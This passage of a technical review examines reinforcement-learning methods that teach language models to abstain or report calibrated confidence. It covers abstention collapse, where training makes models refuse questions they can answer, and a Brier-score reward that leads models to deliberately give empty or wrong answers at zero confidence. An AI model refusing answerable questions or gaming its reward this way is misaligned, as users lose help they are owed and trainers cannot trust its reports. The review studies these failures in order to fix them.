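
Tsvilodub and colleagues instead reward a model for stopping soon after it notices the gap. If the reasoning has $n$ sentences and the $k$th is the first to mention missing information, their GRPO reward is

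$$0.5 + 0.5 \times \text{correct} - 0.5 \times \frac{n-k}{n},$$

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer or a justified abstention and 0 otherwise. A justified abstention that mentions the gap in sentence 10 earns 0.625 if the reasoning runs to 40 sentences, and 1 if it stops there. Across four models, this raised abstention on unanswerable questions by 17.5 points and lowered accuracy on answerable ones by 3. A reward for correctness alone also improved abstention, with a loss of 2 points. The clearer benefit was length, since reasoning on unanswerable questions fell from 1,261 to 591 tokens, compared with 1,170 for the correctness reward.

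### Questions about time

A question can also be unanswerable because of its dates. In an example from *When Silence Is Golden* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o named Pierre Fabre as the spouse of the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967. The right response was "No Answer" because she had divorced in 1965.

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on reasoning from OpenAI's o1, then used GRPO with four responses per question and a KL coefficient of 0.01. They trained and tested on TimeQA, where each question comes with a long document. A justified "No Answer" earned a reward of 1. An answer to an answerable question earned up to 1 for overlap with the reference answer, plus 1 for an exact match. Invented answers and unnecessary abstentions earned 0, and the right format added 0.5.

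The trained model matched the reference exactly on 43.4 per cent of the easier questions and 35.8 per cent of the harder ones, compared with 40.0 and 30.0 per cent for GPT-4o with the same documents. OpenAI's small reasoning model o4-mini scored slightly higher than both, at 44.1 and 37.1 per cent. Compared with supervised training, GRPO increased justified abstentions on the easier questions but reduced them on the harder ones.

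The reward favours answering. Even if the model would find an existing answer only half the time, abstaining has the higher expected reward only when the question is more likely than not to be unanswerable. Only 12.4 per cent of the easier training questions were unanswerable, and the model rarely abstained. When Zhou and colleagues raised the share to 50 per cent, it abstained on every question. In the AWA-RL experiments, search agents were similarly sensitive to the mix of answerable and unanswerable questions, but the effect also depended on earlier fine-tuning.

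### Whether the skill carries over

Kirichenko and colleagues divide unanswerable questions into six overlapping kinds:

- Answer unknown: nobody has an agreed answer, as with the location of aliens.
- False premise: the question assumes something untrue, as with the apple tree.
- Stale: the answer may have changed since the model's training.
- Subjective: the answer depends on personal views or experience.
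- Underspecified context: a necessary detail is missing, such as a dog's weight when its owner asks how much of a drug to give per kilogram.
- Underspecified intent: it is unclear what the user means, as in "Who is the prime minister?" without a country.

In the 2025 tests, some models abstained almost perfectly on a set of questions with unknown answers but almost never on MediQ, a set of medical cases with missing details. In a series of Tülu 3 models, supervised and preference training improved abstention on most kinds of unanswerable question but made it worse on questions with underspecified context.

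The evidence that abstention carries over is stronger for new subjects than for new kinds of question. Gu and colleagues' models learned mainly from mathematics and improved on a test that included history and medicine, but every question concerned missing information. Zhai and colleagues also tested Abstain-R1 on multiple-choice questions from outside its training data. On questions from PopQA, training raised the refusal rate for unanswerable questions from 35.8 to 60.6 per cent, while unnecessary refusals rose only from 8.6 to 12.0 per cent. On MMLU, refusals of unanswerable questions did not increase.

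Zhou and colleagues found that training could greatly reduce abstention on other datasets. Before training, their model abstained on 1,266 of 1,531 unanswerable questions from SQuAD, a reading comprehension set, but also on 1,047 answerable ones. After GRPO on the easier time questions, it abstained on only 11 of the unanswerable questions and 4 of the answerable ones. Abstentions on unanswerable MMLU questions fell from 18 to 8 out of 240.

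Learning to give up on hard problems is different from learning to recognise questions that cannot be answered. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, trained a model on mathematics with instructions that ranged from always attempting an answer to avoiding guesses. On AIME, a set of competition problems that all have answers, ordinary binary-reward training gave an error rate of 79.1 per cent. The most cautious instruction cut this to 8.9 per cent, while accuracy fell by only 3.1 points. But the effect of the instructions varied across the 20 datasets of AbstentionBench. TIAR, which was trained on factual questions, also had uneven results there.

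## Why training can end in a model that refuses everything

In some of the training runs described above, the model ended up abstaining on nearly every question. This happened, for example, in runs with the fixed three-way reward in *KARL* and with a small abstention reward in the AWA-RL experiments. In August 2026 Che and colleagues published a mathematical explanation of this outcome, which is called abstention collapse. In their analysis, training can make a model abstain even on questions it would almost always answer correctly. The KL penalty, which is meant to keep the model close to where it started, does little to prevent this.

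The paper studies a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and $-L$ for a wrong answer. Under this reward, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the probability of being correct is above $L/(1+L)$. The main example uses $L = 4.5$, which gives a threshold of 4.5/5.5, or about 0.82.

### Three conditions

In their model, the collapse needs three conditions:

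- Answering every question loses reward on average.
- All questions share one decision mechanism, which has a limited ability to treat them differently.
- Abstaining is an action that the model chooses during training.

Suppose four fifths of the questions are hard and the rest are easy, and a model gets 25 per cent of the hard ones and 95 per cent of the easy ones right. With a penalty of 4.5, answering a hard question earns −3.125 on average and answering an easy one earns 0.725. Answering everything therefore earns about −2.36 per question, which meets the first condition. The best policy would be to answer only the easy questions.

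The second condition makes the hard questions affect the easy ones. In the analysis, the log-odds of answering a question are $v = c_0 + c_1\phi$, where $\phi$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the model's internal signal of confidence. Losses on hard questions push down $c_0$, which is common to all questions, so the model also becomes less likely to answer the easy ones. It could compensate by making $c_1$ large enough to separate the two kinds, but this takes a long time because the range of $\phi$ is so narrow.

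Removing any one condition prevents the collapse in this model. If answering everything gains reward on average, training has no net tendency to lower $c_0$. In a simulation with an average success rate of 55 per cent and a penalty of 1, the model did not collapse. If every question had its own log-odds, losses on one question could not affect another, and with a weak KL penalty the model would come to follow Chow's rule. If the model has to answer every question, it cannot end up refusing them all.

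### Why the reward and the KL penalty fade together

Let $\pi$ be the probability that the model answers a question, so that $\pi = 1/(1+e^{-v})$. If an answer is correct with probability $p$, answering earns $m = p(1+L) - L$ on average and abstaining earns 0. The expected reward is $\pi m$. Since the slope of $\pi$ with respect to $v$ is $\pi(1-\pi)$, the reward pushes on $v$ with a strength of

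$$\pi(1-\pi)\,m.$$

The KL penalty on this decision compares $\pi$ with the starting probability $\pi_0$:

$$\pi\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_0} + (1-\pi)\log\frac{1-\pi}{1-\pi_0}.$$

Its slope with respect to $\pi$ is $v - v_0$, where $v_0$ is the starting log-odds. Multiplying by the slope of $\pi$ gives $\pi(1-\pi)(v-v_0)$. With a KL coefficient of $\beta$, the total push on $v$ is

$$\pi(1-\pi)\,\big[m - \beta(v-v_0)\big].$$

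The reward and KL penalty terms both contain the factor $\pi(1-\pi)$, which approaches zero as the model stops answering. For an easy question with $m = 0.725$, the reward's push towards answering is 0.18 when the model answers half the time but only 0.0007 when it answers once in a thousand attempts. At that lower rate, the KL penalty adds 0.000009 if the model originally answered 88 per cent of the time and $\beta$ is 0.001.

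Because training uses sampled responses, a model that almost never answers produces almost no evidence that answering would earn a higher reward. The KL penalty has the same weakness because it weights each response by how often the current model produces it, so answers the model has stopped giving hardly affect the penalty.

The total KL penalty for abandoning answers is also small. For a model that initially answered 88 per cent of the time, the KL divergence at constant abstention is $\log(1/0.12)$, or 2.1. With a $\beta$ of 0.001, the penalty is 0.002, whereas constant abstention avoids an average loss of about 2.1 in the example above. Even the coefficient of 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* would raise the penalty to only 0.085. Reversing the direction of the KL divergence would help, because the penalty would then grow without limit as answers disappeared.

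### Why the average reward rises

A model that always abstains earns 0. In the example, the average reward therefore rises from −2.36 towards 0 as the model stops answering, even though it also gives up easy questions worth 0.725 each. The best policy would average only 0.145, because just one question in five is easy, so the reward curve of a collapsed model ends almost as high as that of an ideal one.

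The reward rises more slowly as it approaches 0. When the answering probability $\pi$ is small, the push on $v$ is about $\pi m$, which changes $\pi$ at a rate of about $\pi^2 m$. After training time $t$, $\pi$ is roughly $1/(|m|t)$, so doubling the training time halves the reward's remaining distance from 0. Che and colleagues prove a similar law, with extra logarithmic factors, for questions that share a decision mechanism.

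In theory, the collapse is a long plateau from which the model can eventually recover. The decision mechanism learns to separate easy questions from hard ones, until the few questions the model still answers are mostly easy and answering again earns more reward than refusing. But the time this takes grows exponentially with the separation needed.

### How normalisation erases the error penalty

The derivation so far uses the plain reward gradient. GRPO also divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, which changes the effective penalty once answers become rare.

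Suppose one response in a group of $G$ answers and earns $R$, which is either 1 or $-L$, while the others abstain and earn 0. The group's mean is $R/G$ and its standard deviation is $|R|\sqrt{G-1}/G$. The answer's advantage is

$$\frac{R - R/G}{|R|\sqrt{G-1}/G} = \pm\sqrt{G-1}.$$

The size of the penalty $R$ cancels out, so in a group of eight the advantage is +2.65 for a correct answer and −2.65 for a wrong one, whether $R$ is 1, 4.5 or 100. Averaged over many such groups, the advantage of answering is $(2p-1)\sqrt{G-1}$, which is positive when $p$ is above 0.5. The learned threshold is therefore 0.5, instead of the 0.82 intended with a penalty of 4.5. With that penalty, a question that the model gets right 70 per cent of the time has an expected reward of −0.65 for answering, but an average advantage of +1.06.

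GRPO estimates a model's chance of success from the share of sampled answers that are correct. With only one sampled answer, this share is either 0 or 1, so every threshold in between leads to the same decision.

When a group contains several answers, the size of the penalty matters again. For questions with a success rate between 0.5 and 0.82, normalisation discourages answering when answers are common and encourages it when they are rare, so the answering rate settles in between. Enumerating the possible groups of eight gives a settled rate of about 21 per cent for a question with a success rate of 0.6, and about 70 per cent for one with a success rate of 0.7. Under the intended reward, the model should never answer either question. Larger groups lower both answering rates.

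This shift does not affect TruthRL, because its penalty of 1 already gives a threshold of 0.5. When the reward for abstaining is small, the threshold shifts in the opposite direction. In the AWA-RL run with a reward of 0.05, the intended threshold was also 0.05, but normalisation would raise it to 0.5 once answers were rare. This may partly explain why the model almost always abstained despite so small a reward.

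Removing the division by the standard deviation restores the intended threshold, but the model can still end up refusing everything. Discarding groups in which every response earns the same reward does not help. If the model answers once in a thousand attempts, 99.2 per cent of groups of eight contain only abstentions. Discarding these groups makes each update larger, but the trainer has to sample more responses to fill a batch, and the expected effect of the reward per sampled response stays the same.

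### Tests on a small head and on full models

Che and colleagues tested their predictions about GRPO on a decision head with only four trainable parameters. Its input was a single frozen number from Qwen2.5-1.5B, measuring how strongly the model favoured answering over abstaining. The rewards came from a stored set of graded answers to TriviaQA and PopQA questions.

The results matched the theory closely. The theory predicted that when answers were fairly common, the push under GRPO would grow as the answering probability to the power of 0.5, and the measured exponent was 0.507. Without normalisation, the predicted exponent was 1 and the measured exponent was 0.951. The answering rate below which the size of the penalty stops mattering was predicted to be about four times lower with groups of 256 than with groups of 64, and it was 3.79 times lower. Below that rate, penalties of 1, 4 and 9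 had the same effect.

They then trained whole language models with a different algorithm, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which compares each response with the average of the others and does not divide by the standard deviation. Normalisation therefore cannot have caused any collapse in these runs, but the runs also do not test the predictions about GRPO's erased penalty.

The model's first token had to be one of two symbols, one for answering and one for refusing, and a refusal ended the response. Che and colleagues could therefore read the exact probability of answering without sampling. On four fifths of the training questions, the model was right 15 to 35 per cent of the time, and on the rest it was right at least 90 per cent of the time.

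In all three runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's median probability of answering 500 easy questions that were not in the training set fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten steps. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. When Che and colleagues forced the model to answer the same questions, it got 94 to 97 per cent right throughout training, so it had not lost the ability.

A control run shows that the hard questions caused the collapse. It used the same data and random numbers, and kept the KL penalty on the hard questions but removed their reward signal. The median answering probability on the easy questions stayed at 1.000 at every check in all three repetitions. At the end of training, the size of the reward gradient was 108 in a control run and 0 in the collapsed models. The gradient of the KL penalty on the collapsed models' decisions was also almost zero, as the derivation predicts.

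There was only one run with the 7-billion-parameter model. When it had the option to abstain, this model already declined about half of the questions it could answer. Its median probability of answering collapsed by step ten and stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. The median then recovered to 1.0 by the end, but the mean was only 0.65 because the model still refused many easy questions. In the control run, the median rose from 0.56 to 0.93 within ten steps and then to 1.0.

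The late recovery is consistent with a long plateau, but most projects would have stopped training before the recovery. The KARL and Abstain-R1 runs, for instance, lasted a few hundred steps at most.

### How far the analysis applies

Che and colleagues tested only Qwen2.5 models on short factual questions, with a training mixture built so that answering everything would lose reward. They argue that many existing models are at risk, because at least 33 models in the original AA-Omniscience results had negative scores. If a model abstains whenever its confidence is below a sharp threshold, a negative score means that training with the same penalty would initially push it towards collapse. The leading models now have positive scores, although that does not rule out a collapse. Claude Fable 5.1's score would turn negative only if the penalty were above about 3.

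A more important limitation is that Che and colleagues studied refusal as a two-symbol decision and did not test free-form refusals. Models in the other experiments write "I don't know" as ordinary text, with no designated point at which they choose to abstain. The proof for complete responses also assumes that answers and refusals depend on separate parameters, but in an ordinary language model they share parameters. The collapse in *KARL* involved free-form refusals, and Llama's average reward there started below zero, as the theory requires. But the experiment did not measure the gradients, so it cannot confirm the mechanism.

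TruthRL is the obvious counterexample, since its model was trained with the fixed three-way reward and still answered many questions. Che and colleagues reply that TruthRL's training data may not have met the first condition, especially with retrieved documents. That is plausible for Llama with documents, which gave more correct answers than wrong ones on CRAG before training. Without documents, Llama gave more wrong answers than correct ones at the start, yet it kept nearly all of its accuracy after training. Perhaps its decision mechanism could separate the questions it would get right from those it would get wrong better than the theory assumes.

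They also point out, correctly, that a rising reward is no evidence against a collapse. But this does not explain the results of TruthRL or TIAR, which also report accuracy and whose models were clearly still answering questions.

### Training a confidence report instead

To fix this, Che and colleagues propose making the model answer every question during training and report its confidence $c$, a number between 0 and 1. When someone uses the model, a program shows the answer if $c$ is above the chosen threshold and "I don't know" otherwise.

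A proper scoring rule trains the report. Under such a rule, the expected score is highest when the reported probability equals the true one. The Brier score, in the form used here, gives $1-(Y-c)^2$, where $Y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is correct with probability $p$, the expected score is

$$1 - p(1-c)^2 - (1-p)c^2.$$

The slope of the expected reward with respect to the reported confidence $c$ is $2(p-c)$, where $p$ is the model's success rate on the question, so training raises a report that is too low and lowers one that is too high. The factor $\pi(1-\pi)$, which comes from the choice of whether to answer, does not appear because the model always answers. If the model reports 0.1 on a question with a success rate of 0.9, the slope is still 1.6.

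However, the Brier score alone can reward a model for giving wrong answers on purpose. If the model reports its true chance of success, $p$, its expected score is $1-p(1-p)$, which is lowest at $p = 0.5$. A model that is right 30 per cent of the time would score 0.79 on average, but it could score 1 by deliberately giving a wrong answer and reporting a confidence of 0. Adding a reward of $\alpha$ for a correct answer can remove this incentive.

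| Chance of being correct | Brier score alone | With $\alpha = 1$ | With $\alpha = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 1.01 | 1.11 |
| 0.3 | 0.79 | 1.09 | 1.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 1.81 | 2.71 |

When the report is accurate, the slope of the combined score with respect to $p$ is $\alpha - 1 + 2p$. Che and colleagues therefore recommend an $\alpha$ above 1, which makes the slope positive at every value of $p$. When $\alpha$ is exactly 1, the score still rises with accuracy, but the slope is zero for a model that never gets the question right.

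In a simulation where the best policy would answer 47 per cent of questions, a model trained to abstain answered none after 10,000 steps, while one trained to report its confidence answered 44 per cent. Part of this gap came from the KL penalty. When Che and colleagues replaced it with a penalty on changes to the parameters, the model trained to abstain answered 47 per cent. It still answered nothing when its confidence signal was weak.

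They also trained full language models this way, with an $\alpha$ of 2. At 1.5 billion parameters, coverage at the 0.82 threshold rose from 47 to about 80 per cent, and accuracy rose from 43 to 69 per cent. The average squared error of the reports fell from 0.27 to 0.22, which is a modest improvement because always reporting 0.5 would give 0.25. A single run at 7 billion parameters did much better, with 98 per cent coverage, 94 per cent accuracy and a squared error of 0.05. In both cases the confidence came from a linear layer applied to the model's internal state, so these runs do not show whether a model can learn to state its confidence in words.

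### RLCR: confidence in words

The closest precedent, *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), trains a model to state its confidence in words. Its method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has the model write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what could be wrong and a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. The reward is $Y - (Y-c)^2$, which has the same effect as setting $\alpha = 1$ in the formula above.

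Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions came with both paragraphs needed for the answer, a third with one and a third with neither. Training used GRPO with 32 responses per question, but without the KL penalty or the division by the standard deviation of the rewards.

The next table compares RLCR with other rewards. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across ten bands of confidence. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last three columns are averages over six datasets not used in training.

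| Reward | HotpotQA: accuracy (%) | Calibration error | AUROC | Other sets: accuracy (%) | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.7 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Binary | 63.0 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| RLCR with log score | 59.5 | 0.07 | 0.68 | 53.6 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| Brier score alone | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | – |

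RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy. The effect was weaker with Qwen3-8B, whose error was 0.23, compared with 0.36 under the binary reward. Low calibration error is also not enough for good abstention, because a model could achieve it by always reporting its average accuracy as its confidence. A threshold is useful only if confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. RLCR's AUROC of 0.69 is clearly better than chance, but many wrong answers still have higher confidence than some correct ones. Damani and colleagues did not test how well the model abstains with a confidence threshold.

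The last row of the table confirms the flaw in using the Brier score alone. Training started from the model with 63 per cent accuracy. The model learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which made its calibration perfect but reduced its accuracy to zero.

The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, can cause a similar failure even with a correctness reward of 1. Its penalty for a confident error is unlimited, and an honest answer beats a deliberately wrong one only if its chance of being correct is above about 0.65. On an artificial task with five options and little information, the model trained with this score gave an invalid answer nearly every time, while the model trained with the Brier score got 34.4 per cent right. The logarithmic score did not cause this collapse on HotpotQA.

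The goals of accuracy and calibration may still conflict when a model is trained for both at once. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* proves that the gradients for the two goals point in partly opposite directions when a model is overconfident, assuming its confidence and correctness are positively related. RLCR's small loss of accuracy suggests that this conflict need not be severe.

### Normalisation also distorts confidence

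RLCR's removal of the standard deviation matters for calibration. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether disabling a gene would have a strong effect on a cell, with a reward based on the logarithmic score. Standard GRPO produced extreme probabilities and a calibration error of 0.29, compared with 0.04 without division by the standard deviation. In a simulation with known probabilities, GRPO learned to report the lowest available value when the true probability was below 0.5 and the highest when it was above 0.5.

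This happens because the standard deviation of the rewards depends on the outcome. All the predictions in a group concern the same experiment. If most of them are well above 0.5 and the effect does not occur, their rewards vary widely, so dividing by the standard deviation shrinks the penalty for the most confident predictions. If the effect does occur, the rewards vary less, so the division shrinks the advantage of confident predictions by less. Training therefore favours ever more confident predictions. A group of identical answers to a factual question is similar, since the answers are all correct or all wrong.

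*AlphaBet* (2026), which trains agents to forecast events, shows that the distortion can also flatten the probabilities or shift them between outcomes. The paper drops the division too. Che and colleagues recommend the same, although they expect only a small bias that shrinks as groups grow. The results for gene experiments suggest the bias can be much larger.

### Whether stated confidence tracks correctness

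Even without this distortion, a model's stated confidence may reflect something other than its chance of being correct. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asked eight models to answer questions and state their confidence. Kumaran then showed the models their answers again and asked them to choose between giving the answers to a user and saying "I don't know". Kumaran did not mention this choice until the models had stated their confidence.

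Stated confidence predicted the model's later choice to answer or abstain better than it predicted correctness, with an average difference in AUROC of 0.16. For confidence based on the probabilities of the answer tokens, the average difference was close to zero. Some gap would be natural if a model simply abstained whenever its confidence was low, so Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could explain. In the four models that did not reason in writing, the remainder still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance.

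In Gemma 4 31B, a simple classifier could predict from the model's internal state immediately after it answered whether it would later stand by that answer, with an AUROC of 0.94. A classifier for whether the answer was correct reached only 0.66.

This is a reason for caution when applying a threshold to an ordinary model's stated confidence. It is weaker evidence against the proposed fix, because Kumaran did not train the models with a proper scoring rule. RLCR raised AUROC from 0.54 to 0.69 on HotpotQA, which shows that training can tie stated confidence more closely to correctness. Kumaran suggests that future training should also target the internal state that produces both the confidence report and the decision to abstain.

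## Training the model or training a separate checker

If a model reports its confidence in every answer, a program outside the model can decide when to abstain. A developer can also leave the answering model unchanged and train a separate checker to decide which answers to show. In October 2026, Terven and colleagues tested both this approach and reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B. Their checker, which they call a selector, clearly improved on a simple confidence filter, while their changes to the reinforcement learning had inconsistent effects.

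### The score and the questions

The score is the cost-weighted utility described earlier, with $1-t$ for a correct answer, $-t$ for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. An answer that is correct with probability $p$ therefore scores $p - t$ on average, so answering scores better than abstaining only when $p$ is above $t$. At a threshold of $t = 0.85$, one error cancels out nearly six correct answers. An answer with a 90 per cent chance of being right then gains 0.05 on average, and one with an 80 per cent chance loses 0.05.

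The prompt for the trained models states the threshold. Terven and colleagues used thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90 in training and kept 0.65 and 0.85 for the main tests. They trained on TriviaQA, then tested on 2,000 other TriviaQA questions and 500 from NQ-Open, a version of NaturalQuestions without documents. They graded answers by exact match in both training and testing.

### Four versions of the reinforcement learning

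Each training run used 504 questions, three times each, with eight responses every time. The four versions differed as follows.

| Version | Responses compared in | Thresholds for each question | Threshold in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Two groups of four | One, repeated | Same as the prompt |
| B | One group of eight | One, repeated | Same as the prompt |
| C | One group of eight | All three | Same as the prompt |
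| D | One group of eight | All three | Always 0.75 |

Comparing B with A tests the effect of group size, and comparing C with B tests the effect of varying the thresholds. Comparing C with D tests whether making the reward follow the threshold in the prompt helps.

The advantage is a response's reward minus the average reward of the other responses in its group:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R_j = \frac{G}{G-1}\big(R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)\big).$$

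Using this leave-one-out average only multiplies GRPO's usual difference from the mean by a constant (8/7 for a group of eight, 4/3 for a group of four). Terven and colleagues also don't divide by the standard deviation, which matters more because it keeps the error penalty the same size even when answers are rare.

For the group of eight responses to the DuBridge question, the advantages at the lowest and highest training thresholds are:

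| Response | Number | $t = 0.60$ | $t = 0.90$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | +0.69 | +0.60 |
| Abstained | 2 | +0.23 | +0.49 |
| Wrong | 4 | −0.46 | −0.54 |

The higher threshold doubles the advantage of abstaining, but only if the group contains an abstention. If all eight responses are answers, raising $t$ lowers every reward by the same amount and the advantages do not change. The untrained model answered 79 per cent of the TriviaQA test questions even with the threshold in its prompt, so many training groups probably contained no abstentions.

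### The selector and the simpler filters

In the other approach, the original model gives its best short answer to every question. A selector then reads the question and the answer and predicts whether the answer is true. The selector is the same model with a small set of additional trainable weights. It was trained on four answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions, labelled by exact match.

The main baseline is a calibrated confidence filter, which requires almost no training. It asks the original model whether the proposed answer is true and takes the difference $z$ between the model's raw scores for "True" and "False". It then converts $z$ into a probability,

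$$\hat p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha z+\beta)}},$$

with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fitted to 500 labelled answers. The system shows an answer only if $\hat p$ is above $t$. The selector's scores go through the same calibration.

The selector also learns from 8,000 labelled answers, so Terven and colleagues added a control that fits a logistic regression to $z$ using the same labels. This control can rescale $z$, but it cannot learn anything new about the questions or answers.

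### Results on TriviaQA

The table shows results averaged over the two test thresholds and, for the trained systems, over three training runs. Utility is the total score per 100 questions. "Wrong" is the percentage of given answers that were wrong.

| System | TriviaQA: utility | Coverage | Wrong | NQ-Open: utility | Coverage | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, threshold in prompt | −14.1 | 79.4 | 42.9 | −27.9 | 57.1 | 74.1 |
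| A | −0.9 | 27.5 | 28.7 | −3.8 | 12.8 | 55.6 |
| B | −0.1 | 31.0 | 25.7 | −3.6 | 12.5 | 54.1 |
| C | 0.9 | 27.6 | 22.1 | −2.3 | 10.0 | 48.5 |
| D | −2.7 | 46.3 | 31.0 | −7.7 | 23.4 | 58.5 |
| Filter without calibration | −7.5 | 71.0 | 35.7 | −22.9 | 50.7 | 70.4 |
| Calibrated filter | 2.4 | 20.2 | 23.0 | −3.1 | 10.7 | 63.6 |
| Control with the selector's labels | 2.4 | 20.1 | 23.0 | −3.1 | 10.7 | 63.6 |
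| Selector | 4.2 | 30.9 | 14.5 | −1.2 | 9.5 | 43.0 |
| Always abstaining | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | – |

The selector raised coverage from the calibrated filter's 20.2 per cent to 30.9 per cent, and cut the share of answers that were wrong from 23.0 to 14.5 per cent. Per 100 questions, it gave about 26 correct answers instead of 16, while both methods gave between four and five wrong ones.

These averages combine two improvements. At a threshold of 0.65, both systems answered about 40 per cent of the questions, but the selector got 16.2 per cent of its answers wrong and the filter 23.0 per cent. At 0.85, the filter showed only two of its 2,000 answers, while the selector showed 21 per cent and got 11.3 per cent of those wrong. The filter's score separates correct answers from wrong ones less well than the selector's (AUROC 0.78 against 0.85), so it rarely justifies confidence above 85 per cent.

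Calibrating the filter by fitting two numbers to 500 labelled answers raised its utility from −7.5 to 2.4, higher than any reinforcement learning version achieved.

Before testing, Terven and colleagues chose five comparisons to make on TriviaQA. The differences below are in utility per 100 questions.

| Comparison | Difference | 99% interval | Separate runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| B − A: larger group | 0.8 | −2.3 to 3.4 | −2.0, 1.5, 2.9 |
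| C − B: varied thresholds | 1.0 | −2.5 to 5.7 | 5.1, 0.0, −2.0 |
| C − D: reward follows threshold | 3.6 | −2.2 to 8.4 | 5.1, 7.5, −1.9 |
| Selector − calibrated filter | 1.8 | 1.0 to 2.6 | 1.9, 2.0, 1.6 |
| Selector − control with same labels | 1.8 | 1.0 to 2.6 | 1.9, 2.0, 1.6 |

The selector improved on both baselines in every run. All three reinforcement learning changes had a positive average effect, but none helped in every run and all their intervals include zero.

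Three runs can reveal only a very consistent effect. The intervals come from repeatedly resampling the questions and the runs, and about 4 per cent of the resamples contain the worst run three times. A 99 per cent interval leaves out only half a per cent of the resamples at each end, so it extends at least about as far as the worst run's result. A change could therefore pass this test only if it helped in all three runs.

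In *KARL*, groups of eight gave much better accuracy than groups of four. This does not contradict Terven and colleagues' result for group size, because they sampled eight responses in both cases and changed only which ones they compared. *KARL* sampled more responses per question for the larger groups and used them to decide whether to reward abstaining.

### What the reinforcement learning did teach

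The inconclusive comparisons are between versions of the training, so they do not show that training had no effect. Version C gave about 6 wrong answers per 100 TriviaQA questions, compared with 34 for the untrained model with the same kind of prompt, but correct answers also fell from 45 to 22. In an earlier experiment on the same model, utility was 16.7 points higher with a reward that penalised errors than with a binary reward.

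However, the trained models did not learn to adjust to the threshold. When the threshold rose from 0.65 to 0.85, coverage fell by about 20 points for the selector but only 2.0 points for version C. Version D's coverage fell by 2.2 points, although its reward never depended on the threshold in the prompt.

This explains why C has a lower utility than the calibrated filter despite answering more questions with a slightly lower share of errors. In a smaller test of 200 TriviaQA questions, C answered 29 per cent at a threshold of 0.85 and got 27 per cent of those answers wrong. At that threshold, answering raises utility only if fewer than 15 per cent of the answers are wrong, so C lost utility. The filter avoided this loss by answering almost no questions.

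### NQ-Open and the human check of the grading

On NQ-Open the selector had a higher utility than the calibrated filter but a lower one than a system that always abstains. At a threshold of 0.85 it should show only answers with more than an 85 per cent chance of being right, but only 66 per cent of the answers it showed were right. Terven and colleagues had fitted the calibration to TriviaQA and did not refit it for NQ-Open. Refitting it on some NQ-Open questions might have helped, because the selector still ranked the NQ-Open answers better than the filter did, with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.65.

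Some of these apparent errors may be correct answers that exact match rejected. To check the grading, one person reviewed 150 responses, using labels proposed by ChatGPT. Exact match had marked 62 of these responses wrong, and the reviewer judged 40 of them correct, 19 wrong and 3 unclear. The sample was deliberately chosen to cover certain kinds of case, so this proportion may not hold for all responses marked wrong. The reviewer agreed with exact match on all 64 responses it had marked correct.

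After Terven and colleagues corrected these labels, the selector's advantage over the filter on TriviaQA was still 1.8 points, with a 99 per cent interval of 1.0 to 2.6. The reinforcement learning comparisons remained inconclusive. On NQ-Open, the selector's utility rose from −1.2 to −0.4, with a 95 per cent interval of −1.5 to 0.6. Most responses still had their original labels, so the selector might score above zero if someone checked them all.

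The check also leaves open whether the selector partly learned to predict the grader. The selector's training labels came from exact match, so it could have learned to favour answers in a form the reference list was likely to contain. The filter has much less opportunity to do this because it uses only a single score.

### Whether a larger training budget changes the result

The experiment does not refute the better results other studies got with GRPO. Each reinforcement learning run had only 252 updates and 12,096 responses, while KARL's training used about 13 times as many responses. The number of questions alone may matter less, since TruthRL used only 656, though with a language model as the grader. When TruthRL tested a rule-based grader, the model ended up abstaining almost every time, so grading by exact match may have limited the training here.

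The two approaches also used different amounts of data and training time. The selector learned from 2,000 questions, about four times as many as the reinforcement learning used. Each selector run still took less time, about 40 minutes after less than two hours of shared preparation, compared with about two hours for each reinforcement learning run.

In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison with far more training and a language model as the grader. Their GRPO runs went through as many as 10,000 questions eight times, with five responses each time. They set each filter to answer the same share of questions as the TruthRL model, then compared the shares of wrong answers. At coverage $c$, this share is

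$$\frac{r_0}{c} - g - \frac{1-c}{c}\,d.$$

Here $r_0$ is the original model's error rate when it answers every question, and $d$ is the share of abstentions that fall on questions the original model got wrong. The term $g$ is the net number of wrong answers that training turned into correct ones, divided by the number of questions answered. For a filter, $g$ is zero because the answers are unchanged.

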